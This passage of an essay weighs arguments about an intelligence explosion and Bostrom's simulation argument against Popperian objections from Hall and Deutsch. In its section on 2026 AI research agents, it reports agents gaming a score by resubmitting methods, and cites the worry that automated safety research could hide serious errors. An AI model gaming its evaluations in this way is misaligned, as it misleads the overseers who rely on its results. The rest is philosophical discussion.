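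David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses such evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). His argument doesn't depend on people being universal explainers or on a higher kind of mind being impossible. He thinks good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. One of his examples comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. He also expects bottlenecks, since the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed even when other parts get faster.

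In Bostrom's terms, Thorstad thinks recalcitrance rises with intelligence, and even a modest rise would rule out exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, for example, growth is eventually only quadratic, so intelligence increases about a hundredfold when the time increases tenfold.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem, though. While the effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a millionfold. Machine researchers, unlike human ones, might multiply along with the transistors. If they had done so over this period, research effort would have grown a millionfold while the difficulty grew 18-fold, and progress would have sped up. Whether recalcitrance has risen also depends on the unit of progress, since the effort needed for each doubling rose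 while the effort needed for each extra transistor fell enormously.

Thorstad can reply that transistors are not intelligence, and his chess example supports him. Factories also take years to build, no matter how many machines are designing the chips. These objections are better than the appeal to prophecy because studies of research itself can test them.

### AI researchers in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering users. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, get a score and try again. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety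 had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and between them they covered seven of the ten behaviours.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A Popperian could say that only the agents got to learn from their mistakes. Still, the agents did not seem to need human direction, since thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that started without one.

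Another experiment came closer to Bostrom's loop. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet on an index of general capability. In 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model improved a stronger one's behaviour, but not its ability to do research.

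The study also partly supports the worry about copies. When the agents worked on the problem of flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one technique from the leading paper on the subject. This did no obvious harm, since more varied ideas were not associated with better scores. In a separate test on flattery, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they could not, but each condition was run only once.

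All of these agents could use a benchmark to check whether an idea had worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without such a score by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and most of the others did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. Their estimated agreement was only 53% at first, and rose to 68% on the judgements they felt sure of after each discussed disagreements with a partner. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores.

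*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what researchers in the same field published in 2026. The agents had access to the field's papers up to 2025. They were better at finding the directions people were working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts rated proposals without knowing which came from machines, and gave the lowest marks to those with ideas that appeared in no human paper.

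Hall could fairly take these results as evidence that the machines of 2026 are better at searching than at having good new ideas, though the disproof of Erdős's conjecture is an exception. But a takeoff would not require machines with good taste in every subject. In AI research, many improvements in capability can be measured by a score, and agents that can test hundreds of ideas against a score are already useful.

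Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could fall behind capability research. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has been working for days, so each test of a remedy would also take days. If improvements in capability are quicker to test, the delays that Deutsch's followers count on would slow safety research more than capability research.

Weak criticism could also leave mistakes undetected. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research may produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. In the experiment with the ten failures, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same method to get a better score through random variation.

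## Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom's simulation argument also starts from what very powerful computers could do, but its conclusion is about our own situation. It concerns ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of past people, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true:

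1. Extinction: almost every civilisation at our stage dies out before it can run ancestor simulations.
2. Abstention: almost every civilisation that could run many of them chooses not to.
3. Simulation: we are almost certainly living in one.

The simulation hypothesis is only the last of these. Anyone who believes in extinction or abstention can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but avoids naming a number, and says we don't have very strong evidence for or against any of the three. People often tell him that the argument works and that the right option is obvious, but they disagree about which option that is.

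### The arithmetic

Let f be the share of civilisations that reach technological maturity and run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of those runs. If every simulation contains as many people as one real history, the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

fN / (fN + 1)

If there are 1,000 civilisations, each with 100 billion people before maturity, and f is 0.001, then one civilisation runs simulations. If N is 1,000, it simulates 1,000 histories, as many as there are real ones, so half of all people live in simulations. If N is 1,000,000, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and 99.9% of people live in simulations.

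The 100 billion cancels out, so it doesn't affect the result. In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki pointed out that this tacitly assumes that civilisations that run simulations had as many people, on average, as those that don't. Suppose N is 1,000 but the other 999 civilisations each had a hundred times as many people as the one that runs simulations. Simulated people would then make up about 1% of the total instead of half. *The Simulation Argument*, the website where Bostrom collects the debate, describes this as a bug and says either of two patches preserves the conclusion.

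Bostrom expects N to be enormous. In his 2003 paper, he estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating every thought in human history would take at most about 10³⁶ operations by his estimate, so the computer could do it in a millionth of a second. It could fill in details only when somebody looked, as video games do, instead of tracking every atom. So nearly everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation unless f is extremely close to zero, which is possible only if extinction or abstention is true.

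To get from this claim about people in general to a claim about us, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland principle of indifference. If 99.9% of people like you live in simulations, and nothing you know makes you more likely to be one of the exceptions, you should be 99.9% confident that you live in one too. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If you know what percentage of people have it, and you have never been tested, that percentage should be your confidence that you have it.

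The podcaster Joe Rogan resisted this step when he interviewed Bostrom in 2019, suggesting that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come. Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but simulated people could think the same thing, so if everybody guessed that they came before the simulations, almost everybody would be wrong.

### Hall and Deutsch on the hypothesis

Hall discussed the simulation hypothesis for nearly two hours in episode 235 of ToKCast, in April 2025. In the episode notes on Play Podcasts, he says he compares it with other "ultimate" explanations of reality. He then evaluates the arguments of Rogan and the cartoonist Scott Adams, both of whom he counts as endorsing some version of Bostrom's argument. He made a similar comparison when talking to Naval, classing the hypothesis with belief in a God beyond our understanding.

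Hall thinks an AGI would have a mind, so he cannot object to the simulation argument by saying that a computer could never have one. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), Deutsch told Hall and Naval that we may one day download our minds into silicon.

Deutsch objects that if we lived in a simulation, we could never explain the world outside it. He made this argument in *It from Qubit* (2002), a year before Bostrom's paper appeared, against the idea that all of physics is a program running on a "Great Simulator". Because of universality, a computer's output doesn't show which machine produced it. The slow adding machine and the fast multiplying machine, for example, both print 43. People made of software would likewise have "no means of understanding the real physics" of the computer that ran them. Deutsch admits that nobody can prove we are not software, but he says that if we are going to believe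 theories like this, we may as well go back to explaining the world by the sex lives of Greek gods.

Hall read from this paper and commented on it in *ep 178 its bits qubits part 2*. In episode 200 of ToKCast, he and the physicist Chiara Marletto, who works with Deutsch, asked whether the universe is made of information, then turned to the simulation hypothesis. Deutsch comes to the hypothesis from the same question.

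In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (2021), Deutsch said the simulation theory was no more empirical than the theory that Zeus or Odin exists. He said it would be different if we could learn from the theory how to reach the computer's graphics processor and cause strange effects.

Bostrom replies that the simulators would not be supernatural. They would be subject to the natural laws of their own world, and they would not be strictly all-knowing or all-powerful. He also thinks evidence could count for or against the simulation hypothesis. For example, a window might pop up in front of you with a message saying that you live in a simulation. Less directly, if we discovered a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, extinction would become more probable and simulation less probable.

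A follower of Popper wants to know what observation would count against a theory. The pop-up window does not supply one, since no one would give up the hypothesis just because no window had appeared. Bostrom makes the hypothesis even harder to refute by allowing the simulators to fake experimental results and edit the memory of anyone who notices a fault. Such simulators would explain a world with glitches and a world without them equally well, so by Deutsch's standard they are a bad explanation.

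But Bostrom does not use the simulators to explain anything we observe. The Greeks told the story of Demeter to explain winter, and it is a bad explanation. Someone can reasonably conclude that they probably have a stretch of DNA that most people have, without explaining anything. Bostrom bases his conclusion on assumptions about technology, and Deutsch accepts much the same assumptions. Deutsch told Hall and Naval that people with the right knowledge can bring about any physically possible transformation, which would include running ancestor simulations if physics allows them.

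The simulation hypothesis is also a problem for Hall's argument about minds, which treats anything forever inexplicable as supernatural. Bostrom's simulators would be natural, yet we might never be able to explain their physics. This would not show that they had a higher kind of mind, because we would lack evidence rather than the ability to understand it. If the simulators sent us a physics textbook, we might well follow it. So Hall could accept the simulation hypothesis and still hold that no mind is qualitatively beyond ours, but he would need another argument for that claim.

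### Birch's objection

Bostrom's argument may undermine itself if simulated people cannot know the real physics, because it relies on physics to show that such simulations are possible. The philosopher Jonathan Birch developed this objection in a 2013 paper and summarised it in a LessWrong discussion, *[Paper] On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*. He argues that Bostrom needs us to have good evidence about the limits of computation, but no good evidence about anything that would be false in a simulation, such as that we have two physical hands. Yet our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about computers the size of planets. Birch himself thinks we do have good evidence of our hands. If so, we already have reason to think we are not simulated, and the indifference step cannot be applied.

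Bostrom answers such objections by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, and the original argument still holds. Either way, he says, at least one of the three propositions is true.

Birch replies that the second case doesn't work, because once we suppose that our evidence is accurate, we are much less likely to be simulated. He seems to be right. If we assume that we are not in a simulation and that our descendants will run a million of them, then extinction and abstention are both false, and we can reach the third proposition only by ignoring the assumption that we are not simulated.

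Bostrom would do better to deny that evidence about hands and evidence about computers must be equally good. An ancestor simulation copies the simulators' own past, so a physics textbook inside it could be right about computers even though the reader's hands were simulated. But this reply works only if the simulators copied their physics faithfully, and nobody inside the simulation could check whether they had.

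### Extinction or abstention

If Bostrom's argument survives Birch's objection and Hall is right to dismiss the simulation hypothesis, then extinction or abstention must be true, but calling the hypothesis a bad explanation doesn't help determine which.

The extinction proposition fits poorly with Deutsch's optimism. He told Hall and Naval that we could destroy ourselves by making the wrong choices, but the proposition requires almost every civilisation to make such choices.

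The possibility that advanced civilisations choose not to run ancestor simulations would suit Hall better. On his view simulated people would be people in the full sense, so anyone who reran human history would be putting real people through every massacre in it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion made this point about the Killing Fields of Cambodia and expected a future society to forbid such simulations. If moral knowledge grows along with other knowledge, most advanced civilisations might forbid them too. The philosopher Preston Greene has argued that abstaining is also in our own interest, because if we ran ancestor simulations, whoever might be simulating us could shut us down to save computing power.

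Bostrom notes on his website, though, that almost everyone would have to abstain from running simulations. If one civilisation in a billion ran a trillion simulations, there would still be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. A few people acting against everyone else's wishes might be enough. Saying that practically nobody will ever do it is prophecy in Popper's and Deutsch's sense.

### Whether to count people

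Hall's theory of knowledge lets him answer the argument more directly, by rejecting the indifference step. Five weeks before the simulation episode, he released an episode on the evolution of reason with a section on moving beyond "degrees of belief" and another called "Knowing is binary". If nobody should hold beliefs by degrees, then the fraction of people who are simulated, however large, can't determine how confident anyone should be that they live in a simulation.

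That seems to rule out the DNA example too, but Hall could treat it differently. A physical process shuffles genes when parents pass them on, and a good theory of that process gives the chance of inheriting any particular gene. Nobody knows of a similar process that randomly places people inside or outside simulations.

Deutsch discusses Bostrom's argument by name in *The Beginning of Infinity* and criticises the step. He imagines that space is layered like puff pastry, with identical contents in each layer, and that London has a million layers and Oxford has one. Deutsch wakes in the dark and cannot remember which city he is in. A million times as many copies of him wake up in London, but he does not think this is a reason to bet on London. He also sees no reason why running the same simulation of him a million times should make him more likely to be a simulation than the original.

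This is a good objection to counting exact repeats. If a civilisation ran one identical history a million times, N might be 1. But Bostrom's argument also covers simulations of altered histories, with different people leading different lives, and the puff pastry is no reason to leave those people out of the count.

One can resist Bostrom's argument without giving up probabilities. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he is moderately confident that he does not live in a simulation. He thinks simulation scenarios are less probable before any evidence comes in, and that his evidence is more likely if he is not in a simulation.

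The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects only the indifference step. According to *The Simulation Argument*, he accepts that there are many more simulated people than real ones, which Bostrom doesn't claim to know. If Hall rejected only that step, he would still have to accept extinction, abstention or a world in which most people with lives like ours are simulated, though he could guess that he wasn't simulated himself.
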